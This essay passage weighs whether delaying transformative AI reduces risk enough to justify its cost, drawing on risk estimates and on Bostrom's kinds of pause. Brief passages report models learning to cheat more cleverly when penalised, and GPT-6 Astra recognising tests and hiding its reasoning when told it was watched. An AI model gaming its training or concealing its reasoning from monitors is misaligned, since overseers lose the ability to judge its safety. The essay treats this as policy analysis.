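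Christiano's 50% estimate is for losing control of AI, which people might survive. If half of all takeovers led to extinction, his estimate would imply an extinction risk of 25%, and a year's delay would have to lower it by about 0.57 percentage points. His estimate also assumes that AI is developed as fast as possible. He expects realistic policies to reduce the risk, but thinks it would still be exceptionally high.

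Hinton, the departing researcher and Christiano all put the risk above 7%, the level at which a year's delay breaks even if safety improves by 10% a year. There is much less evidence for any such rate of improvement. Amodei expects a year or two to "greatly reduce" the risk, and Lifland thinks making it very small would take many years, but neither says how much it would fall each year. The forum author's figure of half a percentage point a year is a guess, and Binder, Houlden and Bostrom assume the rates in their models.

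Lifland's pessimism is compatible with a strong case for delaying AI by one year. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% of its value each year, it takes 37 years to reach 1%. But the first year removes five percentage points, about 13 times the reduction needed to justify the delay, even though most of the risk remains.

A delay of a year or two could also achieve very little. Christiano says that when developers penalise models for cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and that nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes. Rodriguez reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced released model, could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it that someone was reading it. Researchers who can't measure how dangerous a system is will also struggle to tell whether a year's work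 has made it safer.

### From a preferred date to a policy

Even if we knew both numbers and concluded that AI should arrive a year later, nobody could directly set the launch date. Bostrom declines to draw policy recommendations from his models partly for this reason. Attempts to delay AI can leave the date unchanged, make AI more dangerous or cause other harm.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. An exemption for national security could push AI into military programmes with less public oversight. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI could leap forward when the pause ends, before society has had a chance to adapt to weaker systems. Strict enforcement might lead towards totalitarian government, and a temporary pause could become a permanent ban.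 He grants that campaigning for a pause might do some good even if it fails, for instance by attracting money to safety research.

How likely these problems are depends on who does the pausing, and Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of pause. In one, the leading company pauses and gives up some of its lead. OpenAI did something like this in 2026, when it found that Astra was extremely good at hacking and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks. According to Rodriguez, Astra's testers then told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

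Competition keeps such pauses short. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, even if all of them would prefer a general slowdown. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI's rules let it relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. If one company stops and a rival a month behind carries on, the world gains only about a month, plus any further delay if the example persuades others. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do, which may well be right as a matter of responsibility.

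Another kind is a moratorium imposed by one government. The US government has already delayed some releases. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Such delays keep a model from customers but don't necessarily stop its developer from building the next one, so they may barely change when transformative AI arrives.

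Governments could instead allow development only when a system meets safety standards. Bostrom thinks this might be better than a ban in theory, but he expects the standards to be hard to define and warns of "safety theater" that adds paperwork without reducing danger. Early experience with evaluators somewhat supports that worry. According to thezvi, companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

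The last kind of slowdown Bostrom considers is an international prohibition. It would leave fewer places for development to continue, but countries might cheat, and a strict global regime would be the hardest to end. He is more hopeful about a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

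Whether the United States needs such a deal depends on how quickly China would catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) puts China six to seven months behind, a lead that seems too short for a pause of a year or two. But Chinese companies make much of their progress by following American ones, and would otherwise be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy and might slow down too. ChinaTalk therefore expects limits on computing power or automated research to shrink the American lead without eliminating it. The slowdown of many years that Lifland wants would probably still require an agreement.

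The questions of who pauses and when are connected. Bostrom would have the world hurry to get AI ready and then pause. Christiano doubts that a late pause would hold. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes him as saying that if a company built a very powerful system and then held it back, there is a good chance that someone would steal or leak it. He would slow down now, while companies improve their security, so that a later pause has a chance of working. An early pause may therefore have value beyond its direct effect on safety, though it also risks exhausting the public's patience.

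Governments also change when transformative AI arrives without meaning to. Bostrom lists export restrictions on chips, taxes on data centres and laws that make it harder to lay off workers. Amodei supports tighter controls on chips, mainly to keep China from overtaking the United States. A tax on data centres might be motivated more by electricity prices. If such a tax delayed transformative AI by a month, about 5 million people would die during the delay. On the view that counts only people now alive, the tax would need to lower extinction risk by about 0.06 percentage points to make up for those deaths.

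That is harder to achieve with an accidental delay than with a planned one, because nobody has arranged to use the month for safety research. The tax might still help if it slowed the most dangerous training more than it slowed safety work, but it might do harm if it drove data centres to countries with weaker rules. Export controls are even harder to judge. They might delay China's most advanced AI by years without delaying the world's first transformative AI, in which case they would mainly affect who launches it and how careful those people are.
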